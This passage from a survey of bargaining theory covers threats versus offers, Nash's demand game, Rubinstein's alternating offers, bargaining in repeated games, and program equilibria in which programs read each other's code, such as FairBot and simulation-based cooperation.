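The ROSE procedure assumes that players respond to offers and ignore threats. The first mover expects the second to choose the best reply, and disregards any plan to punish him for his own choice. Diffractor deliberately allows no further commitments, because if the second mover could commit to a way of responding, the first could commit to a way of responding to that, and so on, with each side threatening the most harm it could do.

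Players who ignore threats can still reach a bad outcome if nobody has the first move. In Chicken, two drivers who both ignore threats may crash, because each sees the other's refusal to swerve as a threat. In the ROSE procedure, a coin toss decides whose commitment comes first.

It is also hard to say which actions are threats. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that carrying out a threat is usually irrational or bad for the person who made it. This is true of Alice's button, but also of ordinary haggling, where a seller who values a widget at $5 gives up a $3 gain by refusing an offer of $8.

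We could instead define a threat as something that would leave its target worse off than some default, while a refusal to trade would only leave them at the default. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives cases where the default is unclear. If two people must trade food and water to survive, it is odd to call their deaths the default when neither would let that happen. A photographer who sells pictures back to an adulterous couple is a blackmailer, but if the couple had wandered into a picture of someone else, the money might be a reasonable fee for suppressing it.

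A test from online discussions of decision theory doesn't rely on a default outcome. A demand is extortion if the target would be better off with a reputation for never paying, and trade if the target would be better off with a reputation for paying. Alice's demand is extortion, because if she knew that Bob never paid, she would save her $500 and leave his money alone. The baker's is trade, because he wouldn't bake for a customer who he knew never paid. The test also distinguishes a neighbour who loves loud music but would turn it down for $10 from one who plays it only to collect the $10. A reputation for never paying would stop only the second neighbour from playing it.

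Someone could pass this test by learning to enjoy doing harm. If pressing the button were worth $3,000 to Alice after its cost, she would press it even if Bob never paid, and under the ROSE value he would pay her $3,000 not to. The test also doesn't depend on whether a demand is justified. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat, yet a thief might also benefit from a reputation for being impossible to deter.

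Under the ROSE value, the effect of refusing to trade depends on how we describe the game. Suppose a buyer values the widget at $13. If the seller can only hand it over or keep it, the price is $5, as with the baker's loaf. If each side can commit to a price and refuse all others, the first mover takes the whole gain, and averaging over who moves first gives a price of $9. The demand "no widget unless you pay $13" has the same form as a conditional threat, so a solution that gave no weight to such demands would leave the seller with $5.

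A commenter on *Duller blackmail definitions* doubted that there is a real distinction between threats and offers. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The commenter concluded that calling such a proposal blackmail is just what deciding to reject it feels like. If so, an agent has to know what share is fair before it can tell a threat from an offer.

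## Bargaining procedures and repeated games

Nash's axioms describe a reasonable agreement, but selfish players need not satisfy them. Nash therefore also modelled negotiation as a non-cooperative game with definite moves and looked for its equilibria. If a plausible procedure leads selfish players to the point that the axioms select, the two approaches support each other. Economists call this line of work the Nash program. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys its early results.

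### Simultaneous demands

In Nash's 1953 demand game, each player names a payoff without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands are feasible together, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs.

Suppose disagreement gives (0,0) and the frontier is x + y = 8. If player 2 demands 2, player 1 should demand 6, since a lower demand gets him less and a higher one gets him nothing. Player 2's best reply to 6 is 2, so these demands are an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to every other efficient split. Both players demanding 8 is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by asking for less.

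Nash's way out was to make the edge of the feasible set slightly uncertain. Let h(x, y) be the probability, on which both players agree, that the demands x and y are compatible. It equals 1 except near the frontier, where it falls smoothly to 0. Player 1 expects x·h and player 2 expects y·h. In an equilibrium where agreement is possible, a small change in either demand must not help the player who makes it, so

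h + x·h₁ = 0 and h + y·h₂ = 0,

where h₁ and h₂ are the (negative) rates at which h changes as player 1's or player 2's demand rises. It follows that x·h₁ = y·h₂.

At the equilibrium, if player 1's demand rises by a small amount, player 2's must fall by h₁/h₂ = y/x times that amount to keep h constant. The same trade-off keeps the product xy constant, so the equilibrium has the largest Nash product among all pairs of demands that are equally likely to be compatible. As the uncertainty shrinks, these pairs approach the frontier, and the equilibrium approaches the Nash point.

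When the frontier is straight and the players demand (6,2), a slightly higher demand adds the same risk of failure whoever makes it, but player 1 has 6 to lose and player 2 has only 2. So if player 1 is content with his demand, player 2 will want to raise hers.

For example, suppose the players' demands are certain to be compatible if they total 7 or less. Between 7 and 8, the probability that they are compatible is 1 − z², where z is how far the total is from 7 to 8, as a fraction. Each player then demands about 3.57, and the demands are compatible with probability 0.98. If the uncertain range is only from 7.9 to 8, each player demands about 3.95.

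### How much the uncertainty assumes

This result requires the probability of success to fall smoothly. Suppose instead that the true limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 7.9 and 8. The probability then falls in a straight line, with a kink at 7.9. Asking for 0.01 more than the safe total adds a 10% chance of losing everything, which is a bad bet for anyone whose demand is more than 0.1. Every split of 7.9 that gives each player at least 0.1 is therefore still an equilibrium, so the uncertainty rules out few of the possible splits. Binmore and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the probability has no kinks.

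The uncertainty must also affect both players in the same way. In *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) let the same function h enter the two players' payoffs with different exponents. If player 1's expected payoff is x·h^(2/3) and player 2's is y·h², then h = 0.9 gives player 1 a 93% chance of success and player 2 an 81% chance. Player 1 can therefore demand more, and on the frontier x + y = 8 the demands approach (6,2) as the uncertainty vanishes. Other exponents lead to other splits, so every weighted Nash solution that gives both players some weight is the limit of some smoothing. Duman and Trockel conclude that the symmetric solution is no more stable than the rest.

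That conclusion relies on unequal smoothing, under which the two players assign different probabilities to the same event and one of them is always more optimistic. Shared uncertainty is a more natural starting point for players who have the same information. But the result does show that the equal split in Nash's procedure, which has no symmetry axiom, comes from both players sharing the function h.

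Duman and Trockel recount an older objection from Luce and Raiffa, who accepted Nash's mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant." It is unclear why players who know exactly where the frontier is should behave as if they didn't.

Another argument for the Nash solution is based on which player should concede. Suppose player 1 demands the split (5,3) and player 2 demands (2,6), and each can either hold out or accept the other's proposal. If both hold out, they get nothing. Compared with accepting, player 1 gains 3 by holding out if player 2 accepts, and loses 2 if both hold out. Player 2 would gain 3 or lose 3. By Frederik Zeuthen's principle, player 2 should concede, because she has less to gain relative to what she risks. The principle always favours the proposal with the larger Nash product, here 15 against 12. Harsanyi used it to defend Nash's solution, but he needed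 extra principles of rationality to choose among this small game's three equilibria.

### Alternating offers

In a street market, one side names a price and the other accepts it or names another. Neither side is bound by its earlier offers. Ariel Rubinstein analysed this procedure in 1982, with no limit on the number of rounds.

Let the players divide a surplus of 1, with player 1 making the first offer. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary Nash equilibrium rules out little here, because a player could get any share by threatening never to accept less. Rubinstein therefore used subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be a best reply after every possible history. A player can then ignore a "final offer" that the other side would not stand by.

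Suppose whoever makes an offer can expect the share m. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets m then, which is worth δm now. The current proposer has to offer exactly δm and keeps 1 − δm. So m = 1 − δm, which gives

m = 1/(1 + δ).

The players agree immediately. With δ = 0.9, the first mover gets about 0.526 and the other player gets about 0.474. With δ = 0.99, they get about 0.5025 and 0.4975.

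This reasoning assumed that a proposer's share is the same in every equilibrium, but a proof by Shaked and Sutton removes that assumption. Let M be the most a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the least. The other player accepts any offer worth more than δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. The other player can also refuse and get at least δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Subtracting the first bound from the second shows that M − m is at most δ(M − m). Since δ is less than 1, M and m are equal.

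The link to the Nash product also holds for curved frontiers. Let player 1's offer give payoffs (u₁, u₂) and player 2's offer give (v₁, v₂). Each offer leaves the other player just willing to accept, so u₂ = δv₂ and v₁ = δu₁. The two offers therefore have the same Nash product, u₁u₂ = v₁v₂. As δ approaches 1, the offers move together, and because their products are always equal, they can only meet at the point on the frontier where the product is largest.

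Unequal patience leads to a weighted Nash solution. If player 1 discounts the future at 5% a year and player 2 at 15%, player 1's share of a fixed sum approaches three quarters as the time between offers shrinks. The axioms without symmetry allowed any weights, but this procedure derives them from the players' discount rates, which we could measure.

### Delay, breakdown and walking away

Players may also want to settle quickly because the talks could collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model where players prefer to agree sooner with one where each refusal carries a small risk of permanent breakdown. Both lead to the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but the utilities and the disagreement point must fit the source of that pressure, whether impatience or the risk of breakdown.

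When talks may break down, the relevant utilities are those that describe each side's choices between lotteries. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the risk-averse country has utility √t and the Union has utility 1 − t. Suppose every refusal ends the talks with probability 10%. The country would then propose a tariff of about 0.37 and the Union about 0.30. If the probability is 1%, the proposals are 0.337 and 0.330, close to the Nash tariff of 1/3. If a refusal only delays agreement, the tariff depends on the two sides' impatience instead of their risk aversion.

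The disagreement point is whatever the players would get if they kept refusing each other's offers. If delay is the main reason to settle, it is their payoff during the delay, such as what a union and a firm each receive while a strike lasts. If the main reason is the risk that talks break down, it is their payoff after a breakdown. When both matter, the point lies in between. Suppose that on the frontier x + y = 8 the players get nothing while they argue and (3,1) after a breakdown, and both discount the future at the same rate. The agreement is near (5,3) if the breakdown rate is much higher than the discount rate, and near (4,4) if it is much lower. If the two rates are equal, the disagreement point is (1.5, 0.5) and the agreement is (4.5, 3.5).

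A player's outside option, the payoff from walking away, has a different effect. Suppose again that delay gives (0,0), but either player can leave, after which they get (3,1). The agreement remains (4,4). Player 1 won't leave for 3 when he can get 4 by staying, so player 2 can ignore the threat. If leaving would give him 5, he gets 5 and she gets the remaining 3. An outside option thus only sets a minimum for a player's share. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that economists modelling wage negotiations often use the outside options as the disagreement point, which would give (5,3) in the example where leaving gives (3,1).

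This result depends on a rule that a player can leave only after refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve its terms. Avner Shaked studied markets in which players can also leave after the other side refuses their offer, as when a dealer on the telephone makes an offer and hangs up. These markets have several equilibria, because the players may or may not believe that an offer is final.

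These models narrow the earlier dispute about fallbacks in the running game. An equilibrium that follows only if someone ends the negotiations matters much less than one the players would be in while they negotiate. But the models take the payoffs during delay as given, so they don't determine whether the players would play (A,A) or (B,B) during that time.

### The limits of uniqueness

Small changes to Rubinstein's model can bring back the many equilibria of the demand game. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a round of delay reduces the value of a player's share by less than a cent, the smallest possible concession. This is awkward because the model yields the Nash solution only as δ approaches 1. Binmore and colleagues reply that people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than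 they distinguish very short delays.

When three players take turns proposing a division and all must accept it, any division can be an equilibrium outcome if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. If two players instead pay a fixed cost for each round of delay, the player with the lower cost gets the whole surplus if they make the first offer, however small the difference.

Other procedures lead selfish players to other solutions. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) lists a version of the demand game that yields the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and a learning process that settles on equal gains. People who disagree about axioms can therefore end up disagreeing about procedures instead. Moving the disagreement to procedures may still be progress when the players use a known procedure, but it doesn't help two players who have yet to choose one.

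### A game between the offers

While two countries negotiate a trade treaty, they go on setting tariffs that affect each other. In Busch and Wen's model of such cases, the players bargain over how to divide a surplus of 1 in every future period, and play an ordinary game after each refusal. In one example, that game is a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
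| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.2, 0.6 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0.6, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

If both defect after every refusal, the disagreement payoffs are always (0,0), and patient players split the surplus almost equally. But they could instead expect player 1 to cooperate and player 2 to defect whenever she has refused his offer. She then gets 0.6 for that period, and he loses 0.2 by cooperating. She compensates him for this loss in her next offer, so refusing gains her a net 0.4. To avoid a refusal, he has to offer her more, and his share falls towards 0.3 as δ approaches 1. If she tried to abandon this pattern, they would return to the equal split, which is worse for her.

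With the roles reversed, player 2's share falls towards 0.3. If the players are patient enough, using these two equilibria as punishments can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than 0.3. For example, the players may cooperate forever for 0.4 each and never sign an agreement worth 1, although both know all the relevant facts. Each demands the whole surplus at every turn because a softer offer would trigger the equilibrium that is worst for the player who made it.

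The game has only one equilibrium if exploitation harms the victim too much relative to the exploiter's gain. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0.9 and the cooperator gets −1.1. Player 2 would have to compensate player 1 by 1.1 to gain 0.9, so the arrangement cannot be sustained. Mutual defection is then the only possible play after a refusal, and in equilibrium the players agree immediately.

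In the running game, by contrast, alternating offers exclude almost nothing. Suppose the players bargain over 8 units per period and play the running game after each refusal. If player 1 plays C while player 2 plays A with probability 1/4 and B otherwise, she gets 8 and he gets 0. His best deviation would earn him only 0.75, so she can compensate him with that much and keep 7.25. She can therefore hold him down to 0.75, and by similar reasoning he can hold her down to 0.6. These are their minimax levels, and patient players could end up with any feasible payoffs above them.

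### Bargaining again in every period

In Busch and Wen's model, an accepted offer ends the game because it is enforced from then on. Many relationships lack this enforcement. An employer and a worker, for example, may have to rely on the prospect of working together again to sustain an agreement, and they can renegotiate whenever they like.

Miller and Watson study players who bargain at the start of each period over how to continue, can pay each other, and then play the game. Their words bind nobody, so an equilibrium could simply ignore them. Three axioms give the words a meaning, as Miller and Watson (2023) explain in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*:

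- If the players agree to continue as they would have after some other history in the same equilibrium, they do so.
- If they fail to agree, what follows doesn't depend on who made the offer, what it was, or whether anyone made a voluntary payment.
- If they agree to switch to another equilibrium that meets the first two conditions, and no such equilibrium is better for both, they switch.

Together, the axioms give each round of talks a definite disagreement point. The players then choose the largest total payoff they can sustain and split the surplus over that point in proportion to each player's chance of making the offer. This largest total is the same in all these equilibria.

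For example, suppose each player in the running game is equally likely to make the offer. The players could start by expecting a public coin toss to decide between (A,A) and (B,B) for any period in which talks fail. They then agree on (4,4), and both play C. Player 1 could gain 4 once by playing A, but the players would then expect (B,B) after any later disagreement, and his agreement payoff would drop from 4 to 3 per period. He could instead make a single payment equal in value to that loss, after which both would play C as before. Either way, his loss is at least as large as his gain if δ is at least 0.8. The second axiom allows this punishment because it responds to what he did in the game, not to how the talks went.

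For patient players in this game, the axioms fix the total at 8 but not its division. The players could just as well start from (A,A) and agree on (5,3). Miller and Watson acknowledge that if the players have never reached an agreement, their initial fallback has to come from outside the relationship, such as from a social norm.

In other games the unique total can be lower than the best feasible one, even for very patient players. Suppose an employer promises a bonus for hard work. After the work is done, the employer can use its bargaining power to negotiate a smaller bonus. The more power it has, the smaller the bonus it can credibly promise and the less effort it gets. Bargaining power therefore affects the amount to be shared, which it never does in Nash's 1950 model.

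### A small chance of stubbornness

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, obtain a definite division. Their players choose actions in every period while they bargain, and can at any time sign an enforceable contract for the rest of the game. This game alone has equilibria all along the frontier, so Abreu and Pearce also assume a small probability that each player is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan, such as demanding 4.5 and playing A until the other side gives in. A rational player can imitate a stubborn one, so each waits for the other to give in.

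Suppose that in the running game both players demand 4.5, and that while they wait, player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B, which gives them 0 and −1. Either could concede and get 3.5, which is 3.5 more than player 1 gets by waiting and 4.5 more than player 2 gets. Each loses the interest on that difference while waiting, and gains 1 unit if the other concedes first. Player 2 loses more by waiting, so she will wait only if player 1 is more likely to concede at any moment than she is, in the ratio of 4.5 to 3.5.

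This helps player 1. A rational player in his position would concede at a faster rate, so each moment he holds out is stronger evidence that he is stubborn. Wolitzky explains that once one player is sure the other is stubborn, there is no point in waiting, so both must reach certainty at the same moment. The player whose reputation grows more slowly makes up the difference by conceding at the start with some probability. In this example, player 2 concedes immediately with probability 0.78 if each player has one chance in a thousand of being stubborn, and with probability 0.95 if each has one chance in a million.

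In general, when the two chances are equal and very small, the player who demands the smaller gain over the waiting payoffs almost always wins. On a straight frontier, each player can therefore secure nearly half of the surplus over those payoffs. Each also wants to shift the difference in waiting payoffs in their own favor, as in Nash's threat game, so as the chances shrink to zero, the payoffs approach Nash's solution with threats, (4.5, 3.5). Abreu and Pearce prove that a player can secure almost this payoff by demanding it and playing Nash's threat in the meantime, even if the other player might be a type that follows a much more complicated plan.

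The result depends on several assumptions. The players discount at the same rate, and each can observe the probabilities the other uses in a mixed action. The possible stubborn types include one that plays the threat and demands the share given by Nash's solution, and a stubborn player announces their plan truthfully at the start. The chances of stubbornness must be small, and their relative sizes also matter. If player 1's were one in a million and player 2's one in a thousand, player 2 would establish her reputation first, despite player 1's advantage in the example. Contracts are also essential, because without them two players who have both revealed that they are rational are back in an ordinary repeated game with all its equilibria.

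Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, return to Nash's two-stage game of 1953 and formalise an idea he suggested but did not pursue for choosing among its equilibria. They apply similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. In a repeated game, a player can carry out a threat while an agreement is still possible.

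### Computing an equilibrium that pays the Nash point

If the players can't sign contracts, each must have a reason to keep to the agreement in every round. Michael Littman and Peter Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-Time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, show how to compute such an agreement for two players who care about their long-run average payoffs. The algorithm finds each player's minimax level and the strategy that enforces it, and uses the two levels as the disagreement point. It then finds the Nash point and a repeating sequence of actions whose average payoffs match it. Finally, it finds a punishment long enough to deter departures from the sequence.

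In the running example, the target is (4.075, 3.925). The players can reach it exactly by playing (C,C) 157 times and (A,C) three times in each cycle of 160 rounds. A player who switches from C to A in a (C,C) round gains 4, then loses 3.325 relative to the average in each round at the minimax level, so deterring the switch takes two rounds of punishment. The players can punish by playing the mixed equilibrium, which holds both of them to their minimax payoffs.

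Because the algorithm starts from minimax levels, it still rewards a player for having a harmful action like D. By the folk theorem for repeated games, similar punishments can also support any other feasible pair of payoffs above the minimax levels. Player 1 could compute a cycle that gives him 5, player 2 could compute one that gives her 5, and both cycles would be equilibria. Littman and Stone's cycle is a good plan for a player only if the other player follows it too.

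## Programs that read each other's code and play an agreed point

Littman and Stone's players keep to their cycle because a player who deviates can be punished in a later round. That is impossible if they play the running game only once. Programs that play on the players' behalf can still enforce an agreement if they can read each other's code, because a program that detects that the other might deviate can punish it in the same round.

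In a program game, players simultaneously submit programs that they can't change afterwards. Each program receives the other programs' source code and then outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, which means that no player could do better by submitting a different program. The term comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), but Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such programs, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that the idea dates from about 1984 and that researchers have reinvented it roughly three times since.

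Each program responds to the other's text rather than its action, because commitments that respond to actions can be incompatible. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to mismatching, no pair of actions fits both commitments. A program's text exists before the program runs, so a rule that responds to the text can always give a definite action.

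### A program that plays (4.5, 3.5)

Suppose the players want to reach the coco value of the running game, (4.5, 3.5). They can do so by playing (A,C) with probability 1/8 and (C,C) with probability 7/8. Each player submits this program:

1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
2. If the texts are identical, read a random number between 0 and 1 from a source that both programs share. If it is below 1/8, play A as player 1 or C as player 2. Otherwise play C.
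3. If the texts differ, play the mixture that holds the other player to their minimax level. As player 1, this means A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. As player 2, it means A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4.

For the first step, the program needs access to its own text. Tennenholtz notes that computers ordinarily allow this. Since von Neumann's designs of the 1940s, they have treated a program both as a set of instructions and as a file that programs can read.

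If both players submit this program, player 1 gets 4.5 and player 2 gets 3.5. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program punishes him, and he can expect 0.75 from A or B and nothing from C. If player 2 submits anything else, she can expect at most 0.6. The punishment applies even to a program that differs from the original only in playing A where the original plays C, because the texts no longer match. Neither player gains by deviating, so the two copies are a program equilibrium.

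### The folk theorems

The same program can enforce other points on the frontier, since the players can reach any of them if one plays C and the other mixes A and C. Every point on the frontier that gives the players at least (0.75, 0.6) is therefore the outcome of some program equilibrium. At either end of this range, one player gets exactly their minimax level and is indifferent between complying and deviating.

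No program can enforce the points beyond those ends. Player 1 can submit a program that ignores the other program and plays the mixture that guarantees him 0.75. Reading this code doesn't help player 2, because her program sees the probabilities but not the action his program will draw.

Tennenholtz proved the general result that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can reach by randomising independently and that give each player at least their minimax level. He noted that this resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, except that the players here meet only once.

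Independent randomisation is enough to reach the frontier of the running game, but in other games it falls short. Kalai and colleagues give this example:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

With a shared coin, the players could choose at random who relinquishes, and each would expect 5. If each player instead fights independently with probability p, each expects 10p − 8p². The maximum is only 3.125, at p = 5/8, because sometimes both players fight and sometimes both relinquish.

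Kalai and colleagues proved a complete folk theorem for two players, which includes every payoff pair that requires a shared lottery. The players can run this lottery without a trusted source of chance. Each submits a device containing a proposed agreement, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposals match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw from the agreed lottery. As long as one player picks their number uniformly at random, the fractional part is uniform whatever the other player picks, so neither can bias the draw. If the proposals differ, both devices play their fallback actions, which the players drew beforehand from their minimax mixtures.

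For the running game, each player would submit the agreement (4.5, 3.5) and a random number, and the devices would play (A,C) if the combined number fell below 1/8. The scheme is also voluntary, since a player can decline to commit and choose an action directly, in which case the other player's device can't condition its action on that choice. The result extends to more than two players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate their randomisation.

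### Enforcing a choice without making it

These theorems show that the program game has many more equilibria than the original game. The original running game has three, while in the program game player 1's equilibrium payoff on the frontier can be anything from 0.75 to 7.4. The rival agreements from earlier sections, such as (5,3), (3,5), (4.075, 3.925) and (4.5, 3.5), all lie in this range, and the players could enforce any of them with the same program by changing the lottery in its second step. Since the same minimax punishment supports all these agreements equally well, its use is no reason to choose the minimax levels as the disagreement point.

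Inefficient equilibria of the original game also remain. If both players submit programs that always play A, neither gains by submitting something else, so the original equilibrium (3,1) is also a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium in pure actions is also a program equilibrium.

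Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria "still require a high degree of coordination". They compare the situation to an estate agent's office where a buyer and a seller can each sign any of a large stock of contracts, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Kalai and colleagues think that people who can talk beforehand will probably manage this. That is plausible if all the contracts are about equally good for both sides. In the running game, player 1 would want the contract for (7.4, 0.6) and player 2 the one for (0.75, 7.25), so they would still have to bargain over which to sign.

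The assumption that the players submit their programs simultaneously also matters. If player 1 could fix his program first and prove to player 2 what it contains, he could submit one that plays (7.3, 0.7) if her program accepts those terms and punishes her otherwise. Her best reply would be to accept, since 0.7 is better than the 0.6 she would get by refusing. A player who commits first can therefore take almost everything, as in haggling where one side names a final price.

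### Proofs in place of identical text

The identity test makes cooperation fragile. Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program is enough to break it. Cooperation also fails if one program is written as "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two players who both wanted (4.5, 3.5) would get (0.75, 0.6) because of such a difference in wording. A program could accept any text on an approved list, but its programmer would have to think of them all in advance.

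*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the test with a proof. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots also cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it might seem that neither could find a proof and both would defect. They cooperate because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true" for some particular P, then it can prove P itself.

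Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making P true. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot searches for a proof that the other program cooperates and defects only if it finds none.

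The argument also works for the running game. Each program plays its part of (4.5, 3.5) if it can prove that the other will play its part, and otherwise plays its minimax mixture. With P as the statement that both play their parts, the same steps prove P. The two programs need not have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, as do some that use different proof systems. A player who submits a program that doesn't provably play its part gets at most the minimax level, so the programs still form an equilibrium.

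FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It uses a slightly stronger system for the second proof. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. In the running game, player 1 would be similarly wasteful if he settled for 4.5 against a program that always plays C, when he could get 8 by playing A.

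Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so Duclaux and colleagues study programs that look only at proofs up to a fixed length. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues specify the proof system in full and express the theory in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

Programs may also have only partial information about each other, such as which family of programs the opponent belongs to. With no information, the program game is the same as the original game. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. In the running game, suppose player 1's program recognises a deviation from (C,C) with probability d and otherwise plays C. If player 2 deviated, she would get 0.6 if player 1's program recognised it and 8 if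 it didn't, so she has no reason to deviate if d is at least 0.54.

### Simulation in place of proof

Proofs are hard to find when the other program is difficult to interpret. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give the example of a large neural network. A program could instead run the other one to see what it does, but if both programs try this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

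In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a way to stop the regress. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies that program's action. When two of these programs meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten runs on average, and all of them return "cooperate".

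Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can either give the other 3 or keep 1. If both use Oesterheld's program, each gets 3. A player who always keeps the 1 against this program gets 1 + 3ε on average, because the program still gives 3 whenever it skips the simulation. This is less than 3 when ε is below 2/3.

In the running game, this method narrowly fails to sustain the agreement on (C,C). Suppose player 1's program plays C with probability ε, and otherwise simulates player 2's program, plays C if the simulated program plays C, and punishes anything else. Player 2 could submit a program that plays A with a small probability q and C otherwise. When she plays A, player 1 is usually playing C, so she gains 4. The simulation uses different random numbers from her real run, so when it produces A and player 1 punishes her, she is usually playing C and loses 4. The simulation happens only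 with probability 1 − ε, so for small q she gains about 4q and loses about 4(1 − ε)q, which leaves her slightly ahead.

The agreement on (4.5, 3.5) fails by a larger margin. Under it, player 1 plays A with probability 1/8 and C otherwise, so switching from C to A raises player 2's expected payoff from 3.5 to 7.125. She gains about 3.625q and would lose only about 3.5q even if every simulated deviation led to punishment, so a smaller ε doesn't help.

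Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it plays its opening action. Otherwise, it simulates every program, including itself, with some numbers removed from the front of the sequence, so that the simulated programs are at earlier steps. It then responds to the whole history of simulated play. This resembles a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. A program can't tell whether it is playing the real game or being simulated, so if it deviates, the other programs will probably detect this at a later step and punish it.

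With the shared sequence, simulation-based programs can reach any payoffs that are feasible with shared lotteries and strictly above the minimax levels, for any number of players. In the running game, these include (4.5, 3.5) and every other frontier point that gives player 1 more than 0.75 and less than 7.4. Oesterheld's original program doesn't extend easily to three players. Each run would have to simulate two others, so for small ε, simulations would multiply faster than random stopping ended them. The new programs always finish, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite unless they store and reuse simulation results.

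Cooper and colleagues show that, without shared randomness, no simulation-based program can reproduce the whole of Tennenholtz's theorem. They leave open which payoffs such programs can reach. In games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, their programs do reach all payoffs that are feasible with independent randomisation and strictly above the minimax levels. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is such a game, but the running game isn't, because the effect of playing A depends on what the other player does.

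Proofs and simulations both let programs cooperate even when different people wrote the programs in different ways. Oesterheld calls this robustness, but he tells Filan that nobody has yet formalized it as a solution concept like Nash equilibrium. One open question is how strongly a program should punish a small deviation, such as cooperating only 95% of the time. This robustness covers only differences in how the programs are written. If each program requires proof that the other will play its part of an agreement, but one requires it for (5,3) and the other for (3,5), better proof methods won't make them agree.

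### Choosing the point from the shape of the frontier

A program that also computes which agreement to play could remove the need to coordinate on one. In 2009, Vladimir Slepnev made two attempts at this. He took it as settled that programs that can read each other's code and use shared random bits can enforce any joint plan, so he asked which plan is fair.

His first proposal used the shape of the Pareto frontier to set each player's bargaining power, which is 1 divided by the range of that player's payoffs along the frontier. The fair point maximizes the sum of the players' payoffs, weighted by their bargaining powers. Doubling a player's utilities doubles the range and halves the bargaining power, so the rule still picks the same outcome. It resembles the relative utilitarian rule that Peitler defends, except that it doesn't use a disagreement point.

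In the running example, the bargaining powers are equal and all points on the frontier tie, as they do under Peitler's rule. Slepnev recognised that his proposal didn't cover such cases.

Small changes to the frontier can also cause large changes in the agreement. If a new joint action made (6, 2.1) possible, the rule would pick it, because its total is 8.1. If the new point were (2.1, 6) instead, the rule would pick that. Player 1's payoff therefore changes by 3.9 depending on where an improvement of 0.1 occurs. Slepnev agreed with a commenter that this instability was a serious problem.

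Another commenter's objection convinced him to abandon the approach. Suppose a rule picks (4,4) in the running game, and player 1 then gains an action that gives him 5 and player 2 nothing, whatever she does. The point (5,0) is below the frontier, so it doesn't change the frontier, and a rule that depends only on the frontier still picks (4,4). But player 1 can now guarantee himself 5 by ignoring the agreement. The objection applies to every rule that doesn't depend on what the players can do on their own.

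### Sharing the total by the Shapley value

Slepnev's second proposal, *Freaky Fairness* (2009), does take this into account. It is a program for any number of players who can pay each other. *Freaky unfairness*, a response by the pseudonymous writer benelliott, sets out its steps:

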